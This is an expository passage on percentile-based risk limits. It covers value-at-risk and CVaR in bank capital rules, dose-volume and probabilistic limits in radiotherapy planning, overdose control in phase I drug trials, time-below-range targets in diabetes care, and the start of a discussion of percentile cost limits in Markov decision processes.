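The capital rules let banks use correlations so that spreading risk would pay. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, found that measures like VaR can have the opposite effect. They proposed four properties that a sound measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". For losses X and Y and a risk measure r, these are:

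- Monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, then r(X) ≤ r(Y).
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every holding doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss k raises the risk by exactly k.
- Subadditivity: r(X + Y) ≤ r(X) + r(Y), so that combining two portfolios never creates extra risk.

VaR has the first three properties but can fail subadditivity. For example, suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. Each loan loses nothing with probability 0.96, so its 95 per cent VaR is 0. Together, the loans lose nothing with probability 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, which is below 0.95, and at most 100 with probability 0.9984. The VaR of the pair is therefore 100, while the two separate VaRs add up to 0.

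A lender with 100 to lend has a VaR of 0 if it lends everything to one borrower, and a VaR of 50 if it lends 50 to each of two borrowers. But the probability of losing the full 100 is 0.04 with the single loan and only 0.0016 with the two smaller ones. Of these two options, a VaR limit of 20 would allow only the single loan.

CVaR ranks the divided loan as safer, as expected. At the 95 per cent level, one loan of 100 has a CVaR of 80, the same as policy A earlier, while two loans of 50 have a CVaR of 51.6. Two loans of 100 have a CVaR of 103.2, well below the 160 obtained by adding their separate CVaRs.

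Because VaR can fail to be subadditive, a bank can't rely on separate limits for each desk to control its total risk. If every desk holds one such loan, each reports a VaR of 0 and stays within any limit, but the bank as a whole has a positive VaR. Regulators also worry that a firm could lower its reported risk by splitting into affiliates.

How much this matters depends on how the losses are distributed. If they are jointly normal, VaR is the mean plus z times the standard deviation. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so VaR is subadditive at any confidence level above 50 per cent. Subadditivity can fail when large, rare losses lie just outside the percentile, as with defaults and the contract described above. Losses on a portfolio of actively traded shares are much closer to normal than losses on a portfolio of loans.

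### Optimising under a VaR limit

The loan example concerns how VaR measures a given portfolio. Another objection concerns how an investor responds to a VaR limit, and it applies even to an investor with only one portfolio. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro study an investor who maximises expected utility while keeping the probability of ending below a floor at or under a stated level. They write this limit explicitly as a chance constraint and place Roy, Telser and Kataoka among its forerunners.

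In their model, the investor can arrange any pattern of final wealth across the possible states of the market, provided that the pattern costs no more than the initial wealth. A dollar delivered in a crash costs more, relative to its probability, than a dollar delivered in a boom, because wealth is scarce in a crash. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. With no limit, the investor buys less wealth for states in which it is expensive, and so ends poorest in a crash.
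2. The limit requires wealth at or above the floor except in states with a total probability of, say, 5 per cent. The investor may choose which states to leave out.
3. Raising wealth to the floor costs most in the worst states. The investor therefore leaves out exactly those, up to the full 5 per cent, and pays to reach the floor in the moderately bad states.
4. The money for this has to come out of a fixed budget. The investor gives up some wealth in the good states and also in the worst ones, where the limit no longer requires anything.
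5. When a very large loss occurs, it is therefore larger than it would have been without the limit.

For example, an investor with $100 faces a boom with probability 0.80, a slump with probability 0.16 and a crash with probability 0.04. A dollar paid only in the boom costs 64 cents today, a dollar paid only in the slump costs 20 cents, and a dollar paid only in the crash costs 16 cents. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, an investor without a limit does best by spending in proportion to the probabilities, with $80 on the boom, $16 on the slump and $4 on the crash. Final wealth is then $125 in the boom, $80 in the slump and $25 in the crash.

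If final wealth must now be at least 90 with probability 0.95, it can fall below 90 in the crash but not in the slump. Reaching 90 in the slump costs 90 × 0.20 = 18. The investor splits the remaining 82 between the boom and the crash in the ratio of their probabilities, 20 to 1, which buys 122.0 in the boom and 24.4 in the crash.

| Rule | Wealth in boom | In slump | In crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 125 | 80 | 25 |
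| At least 90 with probability 0.95 | 122.0 | 90 | 24.4 |
| Priced shortfall below 90 at most 8 | 118.1 | 90 | 40 |
| At least 90 in every state | 105.6 | 90 | 90 |

The VaR limit slightly increases the worst loss, from 75 to 75.6. But it also reduces the average shortfall below 90 across all three states, from 4.2 to 2.6, because the slump no longer produces a shortfall. Basak and Shapiro's theorem about larger expected losses likewise covers only extreme losses, which regulators most want to prevent.

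The third row shows their alternative, which caps the present value of the shortfall. This is what it would cost today to insure wealth up to the floor in every state. Without a limit, that cost in the example is 10 × 0.20 + 65 × 0.16 = 12.4. With a cap of 8, the investor still chooses to fall below the floor in the crash, ending with 40, but every dollar of shortfall now counts against the cap. Basak and Shapiro find that, for reasonable parameter values, expected losses under the VaR limit may be several times those under this rule.

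The VaR limit also changes trading before the final date. When the market has been falling and the investor is unsure of reaching the floor, they hold more shares than an investor with no limit would, hoping that a recovery will bring their wealth back to the floor. They take this risk because missing the floor by one dollar breaks the limit just as missing it by fifty does. If the market falls further, the extra shares make the loss larger. In Basak and Shapiro's model, when many such investors trade with one another, share prices become more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Basak and Shapiro suggest this could help explain the losses of banks and hedge funds in August 1998, if those institutions did manage risk by VaR.

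That explanation depends on the model's single limit on wealth at the end of the period, which leaves the investor free to trade until then. A bank usually recomputes its VaR and enforces the limit every day, so a desk that is losing money and tries to double its position would break its limit that same evening. Daily limits therefore block the gamble on a recovery, at least when the gamble shows up in the VaR. They don't block the sale of contracts that pay out only in a crash, and traders still have an incentive to put losses in outcomes that the limit doesn't count.

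### Turning CVaR into a linear programme

CVaR addresses both objections because it includes the size of the worst losses and is subadditive. Rockafellar and Uryasev made it practical for large portfolios by finding a way to optimise it with linear programming, a method refinery planners already used in the 1950s.

The formula given earlier divides the average excess over a trial threshold ν by 1 − α, then adds ν. Suppose α is 0.8 and there are ten equally likely losses, of which the largest three are 9, 5 and 4 and the rest are 3 or less. The worst 20 per cent are 9 and 5, with a mean of 7. With ν = 5, only the loss of 9 exceeds the threshold, by 4. The average excess over all ten cases is 0.4, and dividing by 0.2 gives 2, so the formula gives 5 + 2 = 7. Any ν between 4 and 5 gives the same answer, while thresholds of 3 and 6 both give 7.5.

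For a portfolio with N equally likely scenarios, let x be the list of amounts held and Lᵢ(x) the loss in scenario i. The problem is to choose x, ν and one extra number uᵢ per scenario so as to minimise

ν + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / ((1 − α)N)

subject to uᵢ ≥ Lᵢ(x) − ν and uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Each uᵢ must be at least the excess of the loss over ν and cannot be negative. Since a larger uᵢ only raises the total, the solver sets each one to exactly max(Lᵢ(x) − ν, 0), and the expression becomes the CVaR formula. Every condition is linear because the loss in a given scenario is proportional to the amounts held. This holds even for options, whose value is not proportional to the share price, because twice as many options lose twice as much. To cap CVaR while maximising the expected return, the investor moves the expression into the constraints and requires it to be at most the limit.

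With 10 positions and 1,000 scenarios, the CVaR method adds 1,001 variables and 2,000 simple conditions, which is a small problem for a modern solver. A 95 per cent VaR limit on the same scenarios is harder because the portfolio may break the limit in up to 50 of them, and the solver has to choose which. The usual formulation gives each scenario a variable that must be either 0 or 1, and such problems can take far longer to solve as the number of scenarios grows. Being easier to solve is a large part of CVaR's appeal, including to radiotherapy planners.

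### The case for VaR and the move away from it

Rowe rejects the view, which he attributes to the writer Nassim Taleb, that the whole enterprise of VaR was wrongheaded and dangerous. He complains instead that risk managers oversold it. Critics also have to address a statistical advantage of VaR. Anyone with a record of daily forecasts and results can check it just by counting the days when the loss exceeded VaR.

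Expected shortfall, the regulators' name for CVaR, is the average loss on the worst days. At the 97.5 per cent level, those are about six of every 250 trading days. One bad day can greatly change the average of six losses, and the bank probably made a different forecast of that average on each of the six days. A fair test must also check whether the bank identified the right days as the worst ones, which is a test of VaR.

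Analysts can score percentile forecasts with a penalty whose long-run average is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true percentile. For the 99th percentile, one such penalty is 99 units for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 unit for each dollar by which it falls short. No such penalty exists for forecasts of expected shortfall alone, but one does exist for forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall together. Expected shortfall can therefore be tested, though less easily than VaR.

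VaR estimates are also less sensitive to single observations than estimates of expected shortfall, the mean of the worst losses. In a historical simulation of 500 days, raising the largest loss from 5 million to 50 million dollars leaves the 99 per cent VaR unchanged, but adds 9 million to the mean of the five worst losses. This stability is useful if the 50 million is a typing error, but it hides the most important fact in the data if the loss was real.

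In rules published in January 2016 and revised in January 2019, the Basel Committee replaced 99 per cent VaR with 97.5 per cent expected shortfall for calculating capital requirements from banks' own models, but kept VaR for backtesting. A trading desk loses the right to use its model if, within twelve months, it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99 per cent level or more than 30 at the 97.5 per cent level.

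The change of percentile keeps the two measures close in ordinary conditions. For a normal distribution, 97.5 per cent expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean loss and 99 per cent VaR is 2.33, so the 10 million dollar position would have an expected shortfall of about 234,000 dollars and a VaR of 233,000. The measures can differ widely when the tail is fat. The contract that pays 5 million after a 3 per cent fall has a VaR of minus 20,000 dollars at either percentile. Its 97.5 per cent expected shortfall is about 250,000 dollars, because the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes include the payout, which has a probability of 0.135 per cent.

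Basel standards bind banks only after national or European authorities adopt them, and adoption has been slow. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the new market-risk requirements to 1 January 2027. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority chose the same date for most of its package, and in July 2025 proposed delaying the rules on internal models until January 2028. The US agencies proposed an expected-shortfall rule in July 2023 but did not adopt it in that form. On those timetables, banks with their own market-risk models still calculate the capital requirement from VaR in all three jurisdictions in late 2026. The calculation also includes a second VaR, estimated from a period of market stress, which the Basel Committee added after the 2008 financial crisis.

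## Dose limits in radiotherapy, drug trials and diabetes care

Medicine also uses percentile limits. Radiotherapists limit how much of an organ may receive a high dose, trial statisticians limit the chance of giving a patient too much of an untested drug, and diabetes specialists limit how long blood glucose may stay low. They rarely call these rules value-at-risk, and the percentage in each rule refers to something different.

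| Rule | As a percentile | What the percentage counts | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30% of the lung receives 20 Gy or more | 70th percentile of dose is below 20 Gy | Parts of one organ | Dose-volume limit, V20 |
| The whole tumour receives 95% of the prescribed dose with probability 90% | 10th percentile of the tumour's minimum dose is at least 95% of the prescription | Courses of treatment with different positioning errors | Margin recipe, probabilistic goal |
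| The next dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose with probability at most 25% | Next dose is the 25th percentile of the maximum tolerated dose | Possible values of one unknown number | Overdose control |
| Glucose is below 70 mg/dL less than 4% of the time | 4th percentile of glucose is at least 70 mg/dL | Moments in one patient's life | Time below range |

### The dose-volume histogram

Radiotherapy damages the DNA of tumour cells, but some radiation also reaches healthy tissue. Doctors measure the dose, the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, in gray (Gy). Beddok, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Primer on Radiation Oncology for Non-Radiation Oncologists*, describe a conventional course as roughly 10 to 40 sessions of about 2 Gy each, spaced so that healthy cells can repair themselves in between. Before the first session, doctors scan the patient and outline the target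 and the organs they want to spare. Software divides each outlined structure into small cubes, called voxels, and calculates the dose to each.

Planners summarise these doses in a dose-volume histogram, a curve that shows, for each dose, the share of the organ's volume that receives at least that dose. Suppose a lung has ten equal parts, and a plan gives 50 Gy to three of them and 5 Gy to the other seven. The curve stays at 100 per cent up to 5 Gy, then at 30 per cent up to 50 Gy, and then falls to zero.

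A common rule in lung cancer allows at most 30 per cent of the lung to receive 20 Gy or more, which planners write as V20 ≤ 30%. At least 70 per cent of the lung must then receive less than 20 Gy, so the 70th percentile of dose is below 20 Gy. This is a VaR limit at a confidence level of 0.70, with dose in place of loss and volume in place of probability. The plan in the example just meets it.

Dose limits depend on the treatment. *Comparison of the KonRad IMRT and XiO treatment planning systems* includes a liver-cancer plan that allows less than 10 per cent of the lungs to receive 20 Gy. Shinde, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-IMPT*, allow 30 per cent of the lung to exceed 15.6 Gy of "biologically effective dose", which adjusts the physical dose for how it is split across sessions.

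Radiotherapists were using dose-volume limits before VaR became a banking standard. Langer and Leong published a method for choosing beam strengths under these limits in 1987, seven years before J.P. Morgan released RiskMetrics.

### Why the limit is hard to optimise

Doubling a beam's intensity doubles the dose it gives to every voxel, and averaging two plans averages their doses. This would suit linear programming, but averaging two plans that meet a volume limit can produce one that breaks it. Suppose a lung is divided into ten equal parts, and V20, the share of the lung receiving at least 20 Gy, must not exceed 30 per cent. One plan gives 50 Gy to three parts and 5 Gy to the rest. Another treats the patient from the opposite side, giving 50 Gy to three different parts and 5 Gy to the rest. Both plans meet the limit, but their average gives 27.5 Gy to six parts, so V20 is 60 per cent.

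A set of plans is convex if it contains every blend of its members, and this example shows that the set allowed by a dose-volume limit is not. A solver that improves a plan in small steps may therefore stop at the best plan from one side and never reach a better one from the other, because every plan in between breaks the limit. In effect, the solver has to select which 30 per cent of the lung may exceed the dose threshold. With 1,000 voxels, there are more than 10²⁶³ ways to choose 300. Exact methods give each voxel a variable that must be 0 or 1, as exact methods for a VaR limit on a portfolio do for each scenario.

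Shinde and colleagues use a faster method without that guarantee. Their algorithm ranks an organ's voxels from the highest dose to the lowest and exempts the hottest ones, up to the permitted share. It then adjusts the beams to bring any other voxels above the limit down to it, and repeats the process with a new ranking. In their prostate case, one of the two plans still broke several limits. Its median dose to the bladder was 44.6 Gy, against a limit of 40 Gy. This may be partly because they later rescaled each plan so that 95 per cent of the target received the full dose.

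Separate limits can also conflict. In *On correlations in IMRT planning aims*, Roy, Das and Nohadani (2016) examined 100 treatment plans for head-and-neck cancer and found that those meeting the goal for the tumour's median dose were less likely to meet the goal for its near-minimum dose.

### Borrowing CVaR from finance

Romeijn, Ahuja and colleagues (2006), in *A New Linear Programming Approach to Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning Problems*, replaced the percentile with CVaR. The planner limits the mean dose to the 30 per cent of an organ that receives the highest dose, rather than the share of the organ above 20 Gy. Radiotherapy researchers call this quantity "mean-tail-dose". The linear programme is the one Rockafellar and Uryasev devised for portfolios, with voxels in place of scenarios. Morén, Larsson and Carlsson Tedgren (2019), in *An extended dose–volume model in high dose‐rate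 brachytherapy*, describe CVaR as a financial risk measure and credit Romeijn's group with first using it to plan intensity-modulated radiotherapy, which varies the intensity across each beam.

Both lung plans above have a mean-tail-dose of 50 Gy, and their blend has a mean-tail-dose of 27.5 Gy. A blend's mean-tail-dose never exceeds the average of the two original plans' values, so the set of allowed plans is convex and a solver can find the best one.

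As with limits on cost, a CVaR cap is stricter than the original rule at the same number. A cap of 20 Gy rules out both original plans, although they met the V20 rule. Raising the cap to 50 Gy allows them, but also allows a plan that gives 50 Gy to the entire lung. Whether the blend is an improvement depends on the organ. If any part of a lung stops working at 20 Gy, the patient loses three parts under either original plan and six under the blend.

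When treating a tumour, the danger is giving too little dose. Guidelines for prostate brachytherapy, in which a small radioactive source travels through hollow needles inside the body, recommend that at least 95 per cent of the target receive the full prescribed dose. Planners call the share that receives the full dose V100. Morén and colleagues warn that an optimiser constrained only by such a rule will lower the dose to the remaining 5 per cent for even a negligible gain elsewhere.

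A small cold spot can sharply reduce the probability of killing every tumour cell. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, each extra gray kills the same fraction of those still alive, and the prescribed dose leaves 0.05 living cells on average. The probability that none survives is then about 95 per cent. If 1 per cent of the tumour receives a dose 20 per cent too low, that probability falls to 90 per cent. With a shortfall of 30 per cent it is 51 per cent, and with 40 per cent it is about 0.1 per cent. V100 is 99 per cent in all three cases. Differences between tumours would make the decline less steep across a group of patients, but a study by Tomé and Fowler, cited by Morén and colleagues, also found a large loss of tumour control from underdosing as little as 1 per cent of the target, even when 80 per cent of the target received a 10 per cent boost.

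### The brachytherapy comparison

Morén and colleagues tested the remedy on scans and needle positions from ten men already treated for prostate cancer. The prescribed dose was 8.5 Gy, and the planner had to choose how long the source would rest at each of 190 to 352 positions. The standard model maximised V100 while keeping at least 90 per cent of the urethra at or below 10 Gy and at least 90 per cent of the rectum at or below 7.2 Gy. The extended model had the same limits but also rewarded a higher mean dose to the 1 per cent of the target that received the least. They used the same solver for both models, and the table gives averages over the ten patients.

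| Computing time | Model | V100 | Mean dose to coldest 1% | Estimated tumour control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Standard | 36% | 2.4 Gy | 38% |
| 3 minutes | Extended | 86% | 6.2 Gy | 88% |
| 15 minutes | Standard | 74% | 5.1 Gy | 77% |
| 15 minutes | Extended | 87% | 6.2 Gy | 89% |
| 2 hours | Standard | 87% | 6.0 Gy | 87% |
| 2 hours | Extended | 88% | 6.3 Gy | 89% |

The large gap at three minutes is mainly due to solving time. For five of the ten patients, the solver had not yet found any usable plan under the standard model. A different algorithm might narrow the gap, but the delay matters in practice because patients are often under anaesthesia during planning.

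The two-hour results are a better test of the measure itself. The coldest 1 per cent received more dose in all ten patients, by an average of 0.26 Gy, or about 5 per cent, and V100 did not differ significantly. The share of the urethra within its dose limit fell from 97 to 93 per cent but stayed above the required 90. With these organ limits, no plan from the extended model reached the guideline's 95 per cent for V100.

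Morén and colleagues also report that mean-tail-dose tracked estimated tumour control more closely than V100 did. They compared 40 plans, but ten came from a model they had built to produce cold spots, which makes V100 look worse than it would on ordinary plans. The tumour-control figures are model estimates, which they recommend using only to compare plans. None of the ten men received the new plans.

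### Probability limits on positioning errors

A dose-volume histogram describes a plan delivered perfectly, but the patient never lies in exactly the same position twice. Part of the positioning error is systematic, such as a shift during the planning scan that affects every session. The rest is random and changes from day to day.

In 2000, van Herk and colleagues proposed treating a margin of healthy tissue around the tumour, wide enough for the whole tumour to receive at least 95 per cent of the prescribed dose with a probability of 90 per cent. If Σ is the standard deviation of the systematic error in each direction and σ that of the random error, the margin is

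2.5Σ + 0.7σ.

The factor 2.5 comes from the 90th percentile. If shifts in the three directions are independent and normal, each with standard deviation Σ, the total shift is at most 2.5Σ in 90 per cent of cases. For 95 per cent, the factor is 2.79. This is the refinery planners' conversion in three dimensions. Random errors need a smaller factor because they partly average out over the sessions. With Σ = 2 mm and σ = 3 mm, the margin is 7.1 mm.

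The 90 per cent applies to whole courses of treatment, not to individual sessions. Because the systematic error repeats at each session, a patient can receive too little dose in the same part of the tumour every day.

*Percentile-based probabilistic optimization for systematic and random uncertainties in radiation therapy* (Fredriksson, Engwall and colleagues, 2026) builds the probability into the optimisation instead of adding a margin. The software simulates 1,000 courses of treatment, each with one systematic shift and a new random shift for every session. For a course of 35 sessions, that would take 35,000 dose calculations each time the solver adjusts the plan, so the software calculates the dose for only 33 shifts and uses those to approximate the rest. *Sparse probabilistic evaluation for treatment planning* (2026) tests this approximation on head-and-neck patients.

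The software gives each course a penalty for how badly it misses a goal, drops the worst 10 per cent of courses and takes a power mean of the remaining penalties. To do this, it raises them to a power, averages them and takes the matching root. Suppose nine courses have penalties of 1 to 9, one each, and a tenth has a penalty of 50. The software drops the 50. The ordinary mean of the rest is 5. Their power mean is 7.2 with an exponent of 8, which Fredriksson and colleagues use, and it approaches 9, the 90th percentile, as the exponent grows. Fredriksson and colleagues call this percentile "value-at-risk", so at least some medical physicists use the term from finance.

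For one patient with a prostate tumour, the method raised the probability of meeting the goals for nearby organs by an average of 13.3 percentage points over a conventional plan with a margin, with similar target coverage. For a second patient, with a brain tumour next to the brainstem, the comparison plan was optimised for the worst of a set of errors. With the method, at least 95 per cent of the target received 57 Gy or more in 88 per cent of simulated treatment courses, compared with 22 per cent under the other plan. The probability of keeping the maximum dose to the core of the brainstem within 54 Gy rose from 30 to 70 per cent.

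These gains look smaller when measured in gray. In the brain case, the target dose reached with 90 per cent probability rose from 56.0 to 56.9 Gy, and the brainstem dose exceeded in 10 per cent of courses fell from 54.5 to 54.4 Gy. When many simulated courses lie close to a threshold, a tiny change in dose moves a large share of them across it. The method also sometimes misses the intended probability. In the prostate case, a constraint meant to hold with 90 per cent probability held with 97 per cent probability for one measure of minimum dose and 72 per cent for a stricter one. Two patients are too few to establish a general benefit, and three of the four authors work for RaySearch, which makes the planning software they used.

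Fredriksson and colleagues accept that their percentile objective isn't convex and may lead the solver to a plan that isn't the best. They argue that optimising CVaR generally doesn't solve a percentile problem correctly, but can produce a good starting plan. In 2019, Tilly and colleagues had optimised CVaR and adjusted the share of worst cases it averages until the plan met its goal with the desired probability. Cristoforetti, Hardt and Wahl (2025), in *Scenario‐free robust optimization algorithm for IMRT and IMPT treatment planning*, avoid percentiles and penalise the variance of the dose, as Markowitz did with returns. They estimate that each optimisation step runs roughly 5 to 600 times faster than with a conventional robust method.

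None of these methods determines which probability a doctor should require. de Jong, Habraken and colleagues (2026), in *Towards consensus on practical probabilistic evaluation metrics for clinical decision making*, tried to derive goals from current practice. They took 60 proton-therapy plans from three Dutch centres, scaled each to meet the existing goal exactly, and simulated 10,000 courses of treatment per plan. In the median brain-tumour plan, there was a 90 per cent probability that 99.95 per cent of the target received at least 95 per cent of the prescribed dose. The corresponding share of the target was 99.80 per cent for head-and-neck cancer and 99.54 per cent for breast cancer. Such a goal combines a percentile over tissue with a percentile over courses of treatment.

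De Jong and colleagues interviewed eight radiation oncologists, who all considered measures of this kind usable but disagreed about the probability level. Four preferred 90 per cent for the tumour, and the others wanted a higher level. Two worried that proton doses fall off so steeply that the tumour could be badly underdosed in the worst 10 per cent of cases. This is the familiar objection that VaR does not measure the size of a violation. De Jong and colleagues suggest that opinions vary because little evidence links particular probability levels to patient outcomes.

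### Escalation with overdose control

A phase I cancer trial tests the safety of a new treatment, usually in patients with advanced cancer who have exhausted the standard options. Investigators use it to find the maximum tolerated dose, the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often a third, suffer a side effect severe enough to count as dose-limiting. Doses far below this level probably don't help patients, and doses above it harm too many of them.

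Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced escalation with overdose control (EWOC) in 1998, and *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) explains the method. Statisticians start with a probability distribution for the unknown maximum tolerated dose and use Bayes' rule to update it after each patient's result, which gives the posterior distribution. The next patient receives the highest dose whose posterior probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is at most a set bound, for example 0.25.

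That dose is the 25th percentile of the posterior. The rule uses a low percentile because the danger is that the maximum tolerated dose is lower than expected. In the form used for costs, the rule requires "dose minus maximum tolerated dose" to be at most zero with probability at least 0.75. Trial statisticians call the 0.25 the feasibility bound and write it as α, whereas here it is ε.

Suppose the maximum tolerated dose is equally likely to be any of ten values, from 200 to 1,100 mg in steps of 100 mg. For simplicity, assume that the starting dose of 100 mg is known to cause a dose-limiting side effect in 5 per cent of patients (the actual method treats this figure as unknown too), and that the risk rises with dose along a logistic curve, reaching one third at the maximum tolerated dose. The first patient takes 100 mg without a dose-limiting side effect. The ten values remain equally likely,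 because the risk at 100 mg is the same for all of them. A dose of 400 mg has a 20 per cent chance of being too high, since two of the ten values lie below it, and any higher dose has at least a 30 per cent chance. The second patient therefore receives 400 mg.

| Maximum tolerated dose | Risk of side effect at 400 mg | Probability before | After no side effect | After a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
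| 200 mg | 98% | 10% | 0.3% | 34.1% |
| 300 mg | 61% | 10% | 5.5% | 21.1% |
| 400 mg | 33% | 10% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| 500 mg | 22% | 10% | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| 600 mg | 17% | 10% | 11.7% | 5.9% |
| 700 mg or more | 9–14% | 50% | 62.2% | 19.6% |

The update multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observed outcome if that candidate were the true maximum tolerated dose, then rescales the results so that they total 1. If the patient has no dose-limiting side effect, the probability that the maximum tolerated dose is below 500 mg is 0.3 + 5.5 + 9.4 = 15.2 per cent, and the probability that it is below 600 mg is 26.1 per cent, so the next dose is 500 mg. If the patient does have one, the probability that the maximum tolerated dose is 200 mg rises to 34 per cent, so any higher dose breaks the bound and the next patient receives 200 mg.

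The bound limits the probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose, which is different from the patient's risk of a side effect. At 500 mg that probability is 15 per cent, but the next patient's chance of a dose-limiting side effect, averaged over the candidates, is about 25 per cent. The two differ because the maximum tolerated dose is a single fixed number whose value is uncertain, while the side-effect risk comes from differences among patients.

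Tighiouart and Rogatko show that the bound also implies a relative weight for overdosing and underdosing. The EWOC dose minimises the expected loss when each milligram above the maximum tolerated dose is penalised (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3 times as heavily as each milligram below it. Similarly, the heating-oil planner's choice of cover implied a price for emergency oil.

Many trials raise the bound as they go, because the risk of a large overdose is greatest early, when little is known. In a trial of the drug R115777 that began in 1999, Tighiouart and Rogatko's group allowed doses from 60 to 600 mg per square metre of body surface and raised the bound from 0.3 to 0.5. After 33 patients, the next dose was 328, the posterior median, and the 95 per cent interval still ran from 160.5 to 536.1. At a bound of 0.5, the next dose is as likely to be too high as too low, so the bound provides little of its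 original protection. *A Bayesian seamless phase I-II trial design with two stages* (2018) raises the bound from 0.25 to 0.5 by the time half of the first-stage patients have enrolled.

The main alternative to EWOC is the continual reassessment method, which also updates a model after each patient but aims for the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. Tighiouart and Rogatko report simulations in which Chu, Lin and Shih compared the designs. EWOC gave fewer patients doses above the true maximum than the continual reassessment method did, whether its bound was fixed or rising. The continual reassessment method and EWOC with a rising bound generally found the right dose faster than EWOC with a fixed bound. A low percentile keeps most patients below the maximum tolerated dose, so the trial gathers less information about the doses near it.

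Most trials can offer only a few fixed doses, so the calculated dose must be rounded. *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) considers rounding down, which is safer, and rounding to the nearest dose, which explores more of the range but can exceed the limit on the probability of overdose. Fixed doses can also leave the final choice well inside the limit. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes a trial of the lung-cancer drug ceritinib that allowed a dose only if there was less than a 25 per cent probability that its risk of a dose-limiting side effect exceeded 33 per cent. At the chosen dose, 750 mg, that probability was 7.3 per cent.

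A single maximum tolerated dose may also be wrong for many patients. In a trial of naptumonab estafenatox, Tighiouart and Rogatko show that setting doses without an important predictor of side effects leads to severe side effects in a high percentage of patients and gives many others doses that are too low.

### Time below range

Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that estimates their glucose every few minutes. Insulin is a common cause of low glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. An international panel (Battelino et al., 2019) advises most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes to spend less than 4 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1 per cent below 54 mg/dL. It advises older people and others at high risk to spend less than 1 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL.

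Diabetes specialists use "time below range" for the percentages of a person's glucose readings that fall below 70 mg/dL and below 54 mg/dL. Limiting these to 4 and 1 per cent means that the 4th percentile of the readings must be at least 70 and the 1st at least 54. In a day, 4 per cent is about 58 minutes and 1 per cent about 14 minutes. A sensor that reads every five minutes produces 4,032 readings in two weeks, of which at most 161 may fall below 70 and at most 40 below 54.

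Unlike a single percentile, a rule with two thresholds is somewhat sensitive to how low glucose falls. But it still ignores how far glucose falls below 54 and how the low readings are spread over time. Suppose that over two weeks one person spends 50 minutes at 65 mg/dL every night, and another spends three hours at 40 on a single night and has no other low readings. The first is below 70 for 3.5 per cent of the time, and the second for 0.9 per cent. Both meet both limits, and the second even meets the stricter limit for older people, despite the dangerous night.

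Two changes to the measure would reveal that night. The first is to apply the limit to each day separately. The night would then exceed it, because three hours is 12.5 per cent of a day. The second is to use the mean of the lowest 1 per cent of readings, which corresponds to mean-tail-dose. This would be about 45 for this person, if the next-lowest readings were near 90, and 65 for the other.

### A share of tissue or time is not a probability of harm

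A critic can object that two of these rules only look like chance constraints. A chance constraint makes the bad outcome unlikely, whereas under a dose-volume limit it always happens in a permitted part of the organ. A plan with a V20 of 30 per cent delivers at least 20 Gy to 30 per cent of the lung in every patient who receives it as planned. This does not mean that 30 per cent of those patients will fall ill.

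This makes no difference to the mathematics, because the formulas need only cases and their weights. Romeijn's group could therefore use a method designed for portfolios.

Doctors choose the permitted share of tissue because of its connection with harm. In a 2010 review of radiation damage to the lung, Marks and colleagues recommended keeping V20 at or below 30 to 35 per cent to hold the risk of pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung, to 20 per cent or less. The limit on the share of tissue is therefore based on a probability over patients.

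How well this works depends on the organ. Shinde and colleagues limit the maximum dose for organs that fail if even one voxel is damaged, and the mean dose for organs that can keep working after losing a small part. A 30 per cent allowance would be disastrous for the spinal cord, where damage to a short stretch can cause paralysis. Even for the lung, a plan can satisfy the V20 rule and still leave the patient with a one-in-five chance of pneumonitis.

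## Planning for a percentile of total cost

A radiotherapy team decides most of a treatment plan before the first session, whereas an agent in a Markov decision process chooses again at every step, after incurring part of the total cost. If the limit applies to a percentile of the total, the best choice depends on how much cost the agent has already incurred.

### Why the cost so far matters

Suppose the first step of a run costs 0 or 6 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent chooses between a sure cost of 6 and a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. The limit on the total cost is 10.

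The gamble breaks the limit with probability 0.2 whether the first cost was 0 or 6. The sure option brings the total to 6 after a first cost of 0, which meets the limit, and to 12 after a first cost of 6, which breaks it. The agent should therefore take the sure option after a first cost of 0 and gamble after a first cost of 6. This rule breaks the limit with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

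A rule that ignores the first cost must treat both cases alike. Always taking the sure 6 breaks the limit in half of all runs, always gambling breaks it in a fifth, and choosing at random falls in between. The best such rule is therefore to always gamble, and its violation probability of 0.20 is twice the 0.10 achievable with a rule that uses the first cost.

Dynamic programming, the standard way to plan in a known MDP, normally produces a rule of this kind. It works backwards from the last step, recording the lowest expected cost from each state to the end. This is valid because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the cost so far adds the same amount to every option and doesn't change their order. The gamble has a mean cost of 2.4, so it beats the sure cost of 6 after either first cost.

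Percentiles don't add this way. The 90th percentile of the second cost is 6 for the sure option and 12 for the gamble, so a backward pass that uses percentiles picks the sure 6 whatever the first cost was. The total is then 12 in half of all runs, and its 90th percentile is 12. The rule that depends on the first cost gives a total of 6 with probability 0.9 and 18 with probability 0.1, so its 90th percentile is 6.

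The repair is to add the remaining budget b to the state, a technique known as state augmentation. Let qₙ(s, b) be the lowest achievable probability that the next n steps, starting from state s, cost more than b. Then

q₀(s, b) = 0 if b ≥ 0, and 1 if b < 0,

qₙ(s, b) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) qₙ₋₁(s′, b − c(s, a, s′)).

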